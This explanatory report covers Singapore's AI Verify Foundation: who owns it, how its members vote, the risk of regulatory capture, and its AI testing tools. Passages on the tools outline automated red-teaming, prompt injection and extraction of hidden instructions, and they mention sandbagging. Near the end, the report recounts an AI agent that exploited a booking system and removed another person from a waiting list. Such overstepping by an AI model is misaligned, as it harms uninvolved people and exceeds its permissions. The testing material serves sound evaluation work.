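# Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and company membership in government AI testing

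## Why governments test AI together with the companies that make it

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit organisation in Singapore that develops free, open-source tools for testing artificial intelligence. The Singapore government launched it in June 2023 with companies as members, some of which sell the kind of product that the tools test. The United Kingdom and the United States also have public testing bodies that work closely with AI companies, mostly by signing an agreement with one company at a time. In all three countries, companies help check their own products. The practical reason is that a government has very little to test without them. The arrangement also raises an old worry that a public body that depends on an industry will come to serve it.

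The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency that both promotes the country's digital economy and regulates its telecommunications and media sectors, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The AI Verify Foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to the Foundation's *About the Foundation*, and its mission is to develop AI testing and persuade organisations to adopt it. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is a separate body that tests AI for safety risks. The institute's *About Us* explains that a research centre at Nanyang Technological University leads its technical work in partnership with IMDA, the government agency responsible for the institute.

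The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI systems before and after their release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) links the new name to a narrower focus on national security. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a small unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

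### What companies have that governments lack

Governments test AI together with companies partly because the companies have the models. Industry produces more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Their developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values a model learns in training). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need both access to a model and the developer's permission to assess it.

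Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also know things that are hard to learn by questioning the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal evaluations.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testers' access to AI models into levels that run from minimal, through the current state of the art, to experimental. At the experimental level, testers get white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. White-box methods have proved the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) on models with public internals, but no outside evaluator had piloted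 them on a closed commercial model when the paper appeared. Experimental white-box work would probably take more than 20 business days. Under the paper's scheme, the company chooses the level after considering how risky its model is, so it decides how deeply testers can examine the model.

Computing power is another reason governments test with companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power used for notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and few public budgets grow that fast. UK AISI is well funded for a public tester, with £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even UK AISI cannot use a public supercomputer to run a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

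Much of the expertise sits in the companies too, and governments get it partly by hiring. UK AISI's chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Companies also build tests for governments. In October 2026 the AI data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It did so through a partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring.)

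*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should verify developers' safety claims. Companies would then no longer be "grading their own homework", and the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical competence. But the auditors would need deep access to non-public information, so they would depend on the companies' cooperation as much as any government does.

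### Testing a model and testing an application

Companies also have the real deployments, in settings like hospitals, banks and airlines where people use AI products. How much this matters depends on whether the test covers a model or an application. A model is the core system, often a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An application is a product built around a model, with company documents, filters, instructions and connected tools.

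The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates the difference with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also act on its own, it may pay out the wrong refund.

Model testers often run the same standard benchmarks on every model, which lets them rank the models. But a highly ranked model may still fail in a product once it is connected to local data and filters. Application testers reproduce the deployment by accessing the system as its users would, leaving its filters and tools in place, and writing test cases that resemble the actual job. For a medical documentation tool, Singapore AISI recommends testing with summaries of exchanges between clinicians and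 patients rather than multiple-choice questions.

The Foundation mostly tests applications. In February 2025 it and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tested real-life applications rather than the underlying models, according to the Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The pilot matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. They usually created test data for each case. The programme that followed, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, is also limited to applications, and the OECD notes that it does not give regulatory approval.

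IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, lets each organisation set its own pass threshold, on the grounds that a medical diagnosis app needs more accuracy than one for general enquiries. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that "passed" has no common meaning across applications.

UK AISI and CAISI mostly test models, and they look for different dangers. CAISI's evaluations focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. An official who tested a bank's chatbot would learn almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent.

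The distinction also determines whose cooperation a government needs. It needs the consent of one of a handful of developers to examine a frontier model before release, but it can examine a bank's chatbot with the bank's cooperation. The Foundation can therefore do much of its work without any frontier developer opening a model to examination, and a long list of famous members is not evidence that anyone has examined their models.

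### Membership and bilateral agreements

Membership is one of the two main ways governments involve companies. A company joins a shared body whose rules give every member of the same class the same rights. The Foundation has two classes of member. At its launch, premier members such as Red Hat and Salesforce were to guide its strategy and the development of its testing tools, while more than 50 general members, including Meta, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines, joined without that role, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

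A bilateral agreement is between one government body and one company, and is often a non-binding memorandum of understanding. The terms can differ from company to company, and the two sides can change them. For instance, in May 2026 NIST announced CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluating models before their public release. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan.

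Companies take part voluntarily under both forms, but they trade different things. Membership of the Foundation gives a company some influence over the making of tests that many others will use, or at least closeness to it. A bilateral agreement like CAISI's lets the government examine a product it could not otherwise see. A company's strongest leverage is its ability to refuse, and it may be able to refuse quietly. In Britain, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give access before release.

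### What capture is, and what would prove it

Political scientists call this old worry regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes it as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushes regulation, on paper or in practice, away from the public interest and towards its own. Most of the bodies described here write no binding rules for AI, so the term has to be broadened slightly to cover them. In a testing body, capture would mean that industry steers the body's decisions away from the public interest, for example over which risks to test, how hard to make the tests or whether to publish a failure.

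Material capture works through money and jobs, such as political donations or the prospect of a well-paid post in the industry. Threats can have a similar effect. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. A company that can withhold its next AI model from a voluntary testing programme can make much the same kind of threat.

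Informational capture arises when officials depend on a firm for the facts they need to judge it. Testers who see only what the company shows them tend to test what the company thinks is worth testing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts AI among the industries most prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated.

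Cultural capture is harder to spot. After long contact with an industry, officials adopt its way of thinking, perhaps without noticing, and cannot easily imagine another approach. The former OpenAI and DeepMind staff at UK AISI may be the reason the institute can test frontier models competently, but they may also have brought the industry's assumptions with them, and an observer cannot tell which from their CVs.

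This is why Carpenter and Moss ask for strong evidence of capture. Anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, and neither is showing that it benefited, since almost any policy benefits somebody. The American case they come closest to proving is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find the evidence of industry action and intent incomplete.

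In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that its findings could be toned down in deference to the tech industry, especially now that its officials informally report to a White House office. The halt may well be bad for the public. But ABC News names no company that asked for it, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so this evidence does not support a charge of industry capture.

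The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving it from statutes. But IMDA's job includes building up the digital economy, and CAISI's includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An agency whose mandate includes the industry's success may be following that mandate when it makes a decision that pleases the industry.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes regulation less valuable but still better for the public than no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They acknowledge that their standard may miss real cases. It will miss more when a body works in private, because proving industry pressure requires accessible records.

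### Three kinds of transparency and five questions

Testing bodies can be transparent in three ways. Transparency of membership means outsiders can see which companies take part and on what terms. Transparency of method means they can read the tests and, ideally, run them again. Transparency of results means they can learn how a named product did.

A government testing body can be open about its partners, its methods or its results without being open about all three. CAISI named its new partners in May 2026 but within months had stopped publishing reports on how systems performed. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but people who download it can't see how any company's unreleased model scored. Full openness about methods also has a drawback, because developers can train a model on published test questions until its score means little.

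Five questions make arrangements as different as a membership foundation and a two-party memorandum comparable:

- Who decides what to test and how strictly? A vote on the programme is worth a good deal more than an invitation to comment on a draft.
- Who pays? The money may come from taxes, membership fees or the firm under test, and companies can also contribute staff time and computing.
- What access do testers get? They may see only what any customer sees, or they may get an unreleased model, its internals and enough weeks to study them.
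- What does the body publish? The answer can differ for members, methods and results.
- What follows from a bad result? The company might have to fix the fault or delay the release, or it might simply thank the testers and launch on the planned date.

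## How the foundation is owned and who votes in it

Companies hold eight of the nine votes on the AI Verify Foundation's Governing Committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy and sets the direction of its product roadmap. IMDA holds the ninth vote and owns the Foundation. Companies could control the Foundation under the committee's rules, but its ownership suggests that IMDA does.

### From a pilot to a foundation

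IMDA built the software before the foundation existed. In May 2022, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, released an early version of AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing AI, for an international pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. From the start, IMDA had consulted AWS (Amazon's cloud computing business), Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as likely users such as DBS, Standard Chartered and Singapore Airlines. More than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, then took an interest in the pilot, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, but it isn't clear how many of them tested anything.

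The Foundation became a registered company on 31 May 2023, according to Scam.SG's *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, a profile that draws on the company register. Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, launched it at a technology conference a week later. The Foundation had seven premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the open-source software company Red Hat, the business software company Salesforce, and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023), a client note from the law firm Rajah & Tann, reports more than 60 general members as well, slightly more than Microsoft's copy of the launch announcement does.

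IMDA said it brought companies in because expertise was scarce. The science of AI testing was young, and the agency wanted to "crowd in" the best people from industry and research. According to IMDA's launch release, Teo accepted that the government could not do the job alone and said the private sector had the expertise to contribute meaningfully.

This is a good reason to ask companies for advice and code, but a weaker reason to give them votes. An open-source project can accept code from people who have no say in running it, and IMDA got help from AWS, Meta and DBS in 2022 without a Governing Committee. Giving a company a vote probably makes it more willing to lend its engineers, and its name may help persuade others to adopt the tools.

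The founding companies said little about influence in their launch statements, which IMDA published as *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. Google hoped the Foundation would promote transparency and accountability, and Microsoft praised the government's leadership. Red Hat wanted to spread testing frameworks through open-source technology, and Salesforce thought open-source tools would create a level playing field. Aicadium was committed to developing technical audits and test labs for third-party testing, and IBM supported the AI Verify framework in its AI governance platform.

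The job titles of those who signed the launch-day statements suggest that some of these companies saw the Foundation partly as a matter of government relations and sales. Google's statement came from its vice-president for government affairs and public policy in Asia-Pacific, and Aicadium's from a vice-president for business development. Only Salesforce's came from someone whose job was AI ethics. The statements themselves are a poor guide to motives, since no company would use one to ask for easier tests.

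### Who belongs now

The nine premier members today are AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. AWS and Dell were the new premier members at the first anniversary celebration, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2024). AWS promised to contribute testing algorithms to the toolkit.

Resaro, which sells AI testing to other firms, describes itself as a "founding and premier member", although it was not among the seven at the launch. It has also contributed algorithms to the toolkit. A firm that sells testing therefore helps write the free tests and votes on what the Foundation builds next. The Foundation also accredits AI testing firms.

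Aicadium moved the other way, from premier to general member. In its launch statement, the company said it was proud to be "a premier member". Nearly the same statement, without the word "premier", now appears in the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*. The Foundation does not seem to have explained the change.

Aicadium's move slightly shifted the balance of votes. In 2023, two of the seven premier members, IMDA and Aicadium, had ties to the Singapore state. IMDA is now the only one of the nine premier members with such ties, and seven of the others are American technology companies. Banks, hospitals and airlines have no votes, even though the Foundation mostly tests the kinds of AI applications they deploy.

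The general membership has grown much faster. The Foundation had over 120 members in total by its first anniversary in 2024, and its page of general members' statements now has more than 250 entries. General members include JPMorganChase, KPMG, Changi General Hospital and the operator of Singapore's zoo.

OpenAI and Meta are general members, as are several Chinese AI model developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Ant Group and SenseTime. The Edge Singapore attributes another of the page's statements to a Huawei executive. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek do not appear on the page, although Anthropic's head of policy spoke at the launch conference. Among the leading American developers, Google and Microsoft can vote, OpenAI and Meta are members without a vote, and Anthropic and xAI seem not to have joined. Membership and voting rights have no obvious connection with how powerful or risky each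 company's models are.

Some general members are open about their business reasons for joining. Amdocs, which sells software to telecoms and financial companies, plans to build the AI Verify toolkit into its services. Protum sells certification based partly on AI Verify's principles. The consultancy BGA sees the Foundation as a chance for companies to shape how technology, testing and regulation develop together.

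Other members have different priorities. Several come from the recording industry, including Warner Music Singapore and the trade body IFPI, and their main concern is copyright. FAR.AI and Concordia AI work on the safety of advanced AI and favour rigorous testing. But none of the statements comes from a recognisable trade union or consumer association, so people affected by AI decisions have to rely on IMDA or the companies to consider their interests.

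The Foundation's funding is harder to trace. Neither its charter nor its FAQ mentions a membership fee, though the agreements that members sign may include one. Many open-source foundations charge the most for the membership tier that comes with a board seat, and a foundation that depends on those fees has a reason to keep its largest payers happy. If the AI Verify Foundation charges nothing, IMDA presumably covers most of the cost, and premier members' leverage comes from their code, staff time and reputation instead.

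### What the charter lets members do

The AI Verify Foundation's short membership charter is the main public document on how companies take part. It has no criteria for choosing between premier and general membership, and separate membership agreements set out each class's benefits and duties. If an agreement conflicts with the charter, the charter prevails.

Each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee. These representatives elect a chair, who can appoint additional non-voting representatives. These could include academics or patients' groups. General members have no seats of their own.

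The committee has five responsibilities. It advises on the Foundation's strategic direction and on contractual membership. It guides the development of the product roadmap and sets the roadmap's direction. It also promotes the Foundation's visibility, including through marketing, and votes on any of these matters that come before it. The list does not include the budget, hiring or the publication of test results.

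Only representatives, the chair, invited guests, designated observers and the Foundation's staff may attend the meetings. The proceedings are confidential unless the committee waives confidentiality, and the committee can hold open meetings. Many boards keep their discussions private, and companies will speak more freely about unfinished products if competitors' customers aren't listening. But the committee's confidentiality also covers decisions and votes. If Google's representative argued against a test that Google's products would fail, the public would have no record of the argument or of what the committee decided.

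The charter also has no rule on conflicts of interest, so it doesn't require a representative to leave the room or abstain when a decision affects their employer's product. It sets no fixed term for the chair and no procedure for removing one. The membership agreements could fill some of these gaps.

The charter is much more open on licences. All new code contributed to the Foundation, and all code it releases, must be under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Contributors sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a declaration that they have the right to submit the code. The contribution process must also bind outside contributors and their employers to the licence. The toolkit's technical documentation is under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. A member is the sole owner of the rights in anything it builds with the Foundation's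 code.

These licences are probably the charter's best protection against capture. If the premier members voted to weaken a test or let it go out of date, a university or another government could take the existing code and keep developing the stricter version without permission. But that version wouldn't have the Foundation's official backing, and companies might go on using the weaker official test. The licences also do nothing about tests that the committee never put on the roadmap.

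### How few votes it takes

The charter sets consensus as the goal. If a decision needs a vote, each premier member's representative has one vote. The table is based on the assumption that all nine premier members have appointed a representative.

| Action | Rule in the charter | Number needed out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting that can make decisions | Two-thirds of premier members' representatives present | 6 |
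| Pass a decision with six present | Majority vote | 4, or 3 and the chair's casting vote |
| Pass a decision with all nine present | Majority vote | 5 |
| Pass a decision electronically, without a meeting | Majority of all committee representatives | 5 |
| Amend the charter | Two-thirds of all premier members' representatives | 6 |

Four of the nine premier members can therefore pass a decision at a poorly attended meeting. Six can approve a change to the charter, so the eight companies, or even the seven American ones alone, could do it without IMDA. IMDA would need three other members to vote with it to block a change.

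A proposal put to an electronic vote might need more than five votes to pass. The charter requires a majority of all committee representatives, and it is unclear whether that total includes the chair's non-voting appointees. If it does, the number of votes needed rises as the chair appoints more people.

IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so one corporate group has two of the nine votes. The charter does not limit related companies to one representative between them, as some open-source foundations do. At a six-person meeting, IBM and Red Hat could carry a decision with the support of two other members, such as Google and Microsoft. The same four could also block an amendment, or prevent the committee from deciding anything by staying away, because the remaining five would not make a quorum. IBM and Red Hat may well disagree on some matters, but a parent company can usually settle a disagreement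 with its subsidiary.

The casting vote, however, helps IMDA. The chair is Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, who developed the AI Verify toolkit, according to SICW's *Speaker* page, a biography for the Singapore International Cyber Week conference. If she is also IMDA's representative, she has an ordinary vote as well as the casting one, and IMDA needs only two allies to win at a six-person meeting. If somebody else represents IMDA, the agency has two people in the meeting. Either way, the premier members' representatives elected her as chair, and the eight companies have enough votes to elect someone else.

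The analysis above treats the companies as a bloc, which exaggerates their power. Google, Microsoft and AWS compete for the same customers. Resaro may do better if customers want more demanding tests, while a company with a weak product would prefer easier ones. Still, the large technology companies share an interest in keeping tests cheap, voluntary and unlikely to embarrass them, so an eight-to-one vote is realistic on those subjects.

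### Why IMDA is still in control

According to a footnote in the charter, premier and general members "are not constitutional members" of the Foundation and have none of the rights that company law gives to members of a company limited by guarantee. This kind of company has members instead of shareholders. They promise to contribute a set amount if the company is wound up, and they have rights like those of shareholders, such as voting at general meetings. Google and the other premier members are members of the Foundation only by contract.

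As the Foundation's sole owner, IMDA is presumably its only member in the legal sense. That would normally allow it to rewrite the company's constitution and to appoint and remove the directors, who are legally responsible for running the company. The Governing Committee is separate from the board of directors. It can amend the charter, but that document describes the Foundation's relationship with its industry partners. Premier members cannot vote IMDA out of its ownership, however large their majority.

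The committee's remit is also mostly "guidance", which a company's managers do not have to follow. However, the committee does set the direction of the product roadmap. This is a valuable power because the Foundation makes testing tools, and the roadmap can affect which risks get a test next year. The charter does not specify how detailed the direction should be, or what happens if the Foundation's staff depart from it.

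IMDA may also control who gets a vote. The committee only offers guidance on contractual membership, which suggests that the Foundation makes the final decision on admissions. If so, and if IMDA kept losing votes, it could have the Foundation admit more premier members. Adding four hospitals or universities that side with IMDA would raise the total to thirteen and the threshold for amendments to nine, one more than the eight companies have.

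In practice the Foundation and IMDA are hard to tell apart. The Foundation's registered address is in Mapletree Business City, the same complex as IMDA's office. Its answers about the testing sandbox repeatedly use the joint name "IMDA/AIVF" for whoever gives guidance or arranges funding. The Foundation's executive director in April 2025 was Shameek Kundu, who had previously worked for an AI testing start-up and for Standard Chartered, according to SCAI's conference biography *Shameek Kundu* (2025).

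If the eight companies voted to take a test off the roadmap and IMDA wanted to keep it, IMDA could have the Foundation's directors overrule the committee. It could also develop the test itself and publish it under its own name. The companies could respond by withdrawing engineers or leaving, which would embarrass IMDA because it has spent years presenting the Foundation as a global community. Neither side would want that conflict, and the charter sets consensus as the goal, so they would probably settle the matter long before a vote.

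This makes companies more likely to capture the foundation by persuading IMDA than by outvoting it. Ong's work at IMDA includes developing the AI industry. If Microsoft's representative told her that a proposed test would discourage companies from using AI in Singapore, her job would require her to take that seriously, however the votes were split.

The companies can also reach IMDA through its advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, which is listed in IMDA's annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* (2025). A former attorney-general chairs the council, and staff of Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Temasek sit on it. IBM owns Red Hat, and Aicadium was Temasek's AI centre, so each of the six founding companies, or its parent or backer, has someone on the council. Salesforce's member, Kathy Baxter, also signed the company's launch statement for the Foundation.

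IMDA's board also has ties to the Foundation's members. Its chairman is a senior Temasek executive, and its directors include executives of Prudential Singapore and the engineering group ST Engineering, both general members of the Foundation. The deputy chairman is the permanent secretary for information and development at MDDI, the ministry responsible for AI policy. Boards of public agencies often include business people, and there is no sign that any of these directors has intervened over a test. But a company that lost a vote on the Governing Committee would still have people on IMDA's board it could approach.

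By its first anniversary, the Foundation had also widened its remit from testing tools towards AI safety more broadly, according to a release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. Ong said at the anniversary event that members would help "flesh out policy and tech products" under Singapore's governance framework for generative AI. Companies' influence over policy matters more than their influence over free software, because outside programmers can check software by reading its code but can't check policy advice that way.

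### What outsiders can't check

The charter and the names of the premier members are public, which is more than many advisory bodies offer. The documents that would show how the Foundation works in practice are mostly missing from public view:

- **Constitution and directors.** The Foundation does not appear to publish either. Scam.SG's profile counts eight officers but does not name them. Singapore companies have to file their constitution and directors' details with the state registrar, which sells copies, so a determined researcher could probably get hold of them.
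- **Accounts.** There seem to be no published accounts showing how much of the Foundation's money comes from IMDA and how much, if any, comes from members.
- **Membership agreements.** These contain members' actual rights and duties, including any fees, but the text does not appear to be public.
- **Minutes and votes.** They are confidential by default, and no record of a committee decision seems to be available.
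- **Technical Committee.** Under the charter, the Governing Committee will form one "at an appropriate time" and decide who sits on it and what it does. There is no public sign that it has. If it does exist, its members could have more influence over the details of a test than anyone on the Governing Committee.

The missing minutes are the most serious gap for anyone worried about capture. The evidence of industry pressure that Carpenter and Moss ask for would be in the record of who proposed what. The minutes could also clear the companies by showing that IMDA's view usually prevailed, or that the companies regularly voted for tests that were hard for their own products to pass.

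The premier members could fix much of this without changing any rules, because the charter already lets the committee waive confidentiality. The committee could publish each year's roadmap decisions and each member's votes on them, while keeping discussions of unreleased products private.

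## The open-source tests and who shapes them

The AI Verify Foundation maintains two main free software tools for testing AI. The AI Verify Toolkit tests traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Project Moonshot tests language models and the applications that companies build on them. The accompanying written guidance consists of a checklist called the AI Verify Testing Framework and IMDA's two Starter Kits, one for language-model applications and one for AI agents. A company can run all of these tests itself on its own product, and some companies that sell such products helped write them.

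### The Framework and Toolkit

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, processes for reaching them and the evidence a company should keep. For example, one outcome is that a company regularly tests its system for possible harms. To complete the process check, the company records whether it does this and points to proof, such as dated test reports. It can track its answers in a spreadsheet or, for generative AI, in a software tool that produces a summary report.

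The Toolkit adds measurements. According to the AI Verify Foundation's software guide, the user loads a model, a dataset of tables or images and the completed checklist. The software treats the model as a black box, according to the foundation's *How it works*, feeding in data and examining the output without looking inside. The tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. For the loan model, a fairness test might compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid. An explainability test estimates how much each piece of information, such as income or age, moved the score. A robustness test distorts the data slightly and measures how much accuracy drops. A report template then puts the charts next to the checklist answers.

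For the other eight principles, the assessment relies on the company's own account, unless the company brings in an independent assessor, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your organisation?* (2023) allows. Self-reporting is hard to avoid, since no dataset can show whether a bank's staff really review the model's rejections. The measured part also involves choices, because fairness has several definitions and a model that satisfies one can fail another. IMDA acknowledges that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The Toolkit also came too early to cover chatbots, and IMDA's website warns that AI Verify cannot test generative AI.

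### How Moonshot runs a test

Moonshot fills that gap. It came out as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It runs benchmarks and supports red-teaming with attacks that can adapt to the application's replies.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through a benchmark run. The user first connects Moonshot to the application with an access key, then picks a "cookbook", a bundle of tests for one risk. The example tests whether the application discloses data it should keep private. The user also connects a second language model to act as judge and chooses how many prompts to send. The judge marks each reply, and Moonshot converts the final score into a grade from A to E. The user can download a report or the detailed results.

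Red-teaming can be manual, with a person typing the attacks, or automated. In a typical automated method, an attacking model writes a prompt, scores the application's reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again until the application breaks its own safety rules. This method finds faults that a fixed list of questions would miss, but two runs may find different ones, which makes products harder to compare.

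### The five risks in the Starter Kit

IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit for language-model applications in January 2026. It covers the five risks that IMDA considers most common for businesses:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy.** Testers compare the application's answers with reference answers or source documents. They also ask about subjects outside its remit, to see whether it declines.
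- **Bias in decision making.** They compare decisions across groups, or change one detail of a case, such as the applicant's gender, and see whether the decision changes too.
- **Undesirable content.** They measure how often the application produces hateful, illegal or policy-breaking text and how hard a user has to push for it. They also check that it isn't so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.
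- **Data leakage.** They try to extract personal details, company documents or the hidden instructions that the developer gave the model.
- **Adversarial prompts.** They try to override the safety rules, either by typing an attack directly or by planting instructions in a web page or document that the application will read.

Testers start with the application's final output. If something looks wrong, they test individual parts, such as the filters or the document search. IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the output looks fine, because an application can find the wrong documents and still happen to give the right answer.

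Moonshot does not yet fully match the guide. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, a page in the software's documentation, still describes four risks and leaves out biased decisions. For that risk, IMDA suggests using the older Toolkit's bias tests on language-model applications. This seems to conflict with the warning on its website, but the tests could work for an application whose output can be reduced to a decision such as "shortlist" or "reject".

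### Twelve failures in 200 prompts

A benchmark consists of a dataset of questions, a metric that defines a good answer, and an evaluator that applies the metric. Suppose a shop is testing its customer-service chatbot, and one question in the dataset is whether a customer can return a pair of wireless headphones. The reference answer contains five claims: the headphones are refundable, the customer has 14 days to return them, the customer pays for return shipping, the refund is in full, and the refund takes five to seven working days.

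The chatbot replies that the headphones are refundable, that the refund is in full, that the customer has 30 days and that the customer pays for shipping. Three of these four claims are right and the 30 days is wrong, so the reply's precision is 3/4, or 75%. It gives three of the five claims in the reference answer, so its completeness is 60%. The shop might forgive an incomplete answer, because the customer can ask again, but fail any reply that contains a false claim, including this one.

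A program that looks for an exact match wouldn't work here, since there are many correct ways to word the policy. The shop would probably use a language model as judge. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent or give longer answers higher scores, and it wants human experts to check a sample of their verdicts.

IMDA suggests 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic. Say the shop uses 200 and the chatbot fails 12. The measured failure rate is 6%, but another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far off the 6% could be. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, is:

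(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 failures in 200, this runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the chatbot's true share of acceptable answers could plausibly be from 89.8% to 96.5%.

The shop sets the threshold its chatbot must meet to pass. For example, Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built for other government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses. If the shop used the same figure for accuracy, its chatbot would fail by one percentage point, but it would pass at 90%.

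| Acceptable answers required | Result with 94% measured | What the interval adds |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Pass | Even the low end of the interval is above the threshold |
| 90% | Pass | The true rate could be just below the threshold |
| 95% | Fail | The true rate could be above the threshold |
| 99% | Fail | Even the high end of the interval is below the threshold |

More prompts would narrow the interval, but slowly. A 6% failure rate across all 1,600 Litmus prompts would give an interval of about 4.9% to 7.3%, which still doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%. The formula also assumes that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. In one of IMDA's case studies, the testing firm AIDX used language models to turn 68 questions into 680 attacks on a company's chatbots. Variants of the same question probably tend to fail together, so a tester learns less from 680 of them than from 680 unrelated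 questions.

IMDA wants companies to set thresholds before testing, so that they can't choose thresholds to fit their results. They may lower a threshold afterwards if they document a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the process. The shop could decide that staff will check every refund and that 93% is now enough. That might be reasonable, but the guide is voluntary and the shop doesn't have to show its reasoning to anyone outside.

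For the worst failures, such as content that breaks the law, IMDA sets the threshold at zero. But finding no failures in 200 prompts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.9%. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, far more than the roughly 10,000 given in a footnote in the kit. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only about a 63% chance of finding even one such failure.

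### Testing how an agent got there

An AI agent can take actions as well as write text, so a test of its final answer can miss the most serious faults. When IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, launched the Starter Kit for agents on 14 October 2026, he described an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent could have received full marks on a test that checked only whether it had secured a place.

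The new kit therefore tests how an agent reaches its result as well as the result itself. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided at each point and whether it stayed within its permissions, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps in the method: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and then continuing to monitor and retest.

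Logs are essential for testing AI agents, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* recommends recording an agent's actions at every step from the first day. The Foundation thinks benchmarks are more useful for testing an agent's components than for testing the finished product. Outsiders would find an agent test harder to repeat than a chatbot test because the tools, permissions and logs belong to the company that runs the agent.

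### Who shaped the tests

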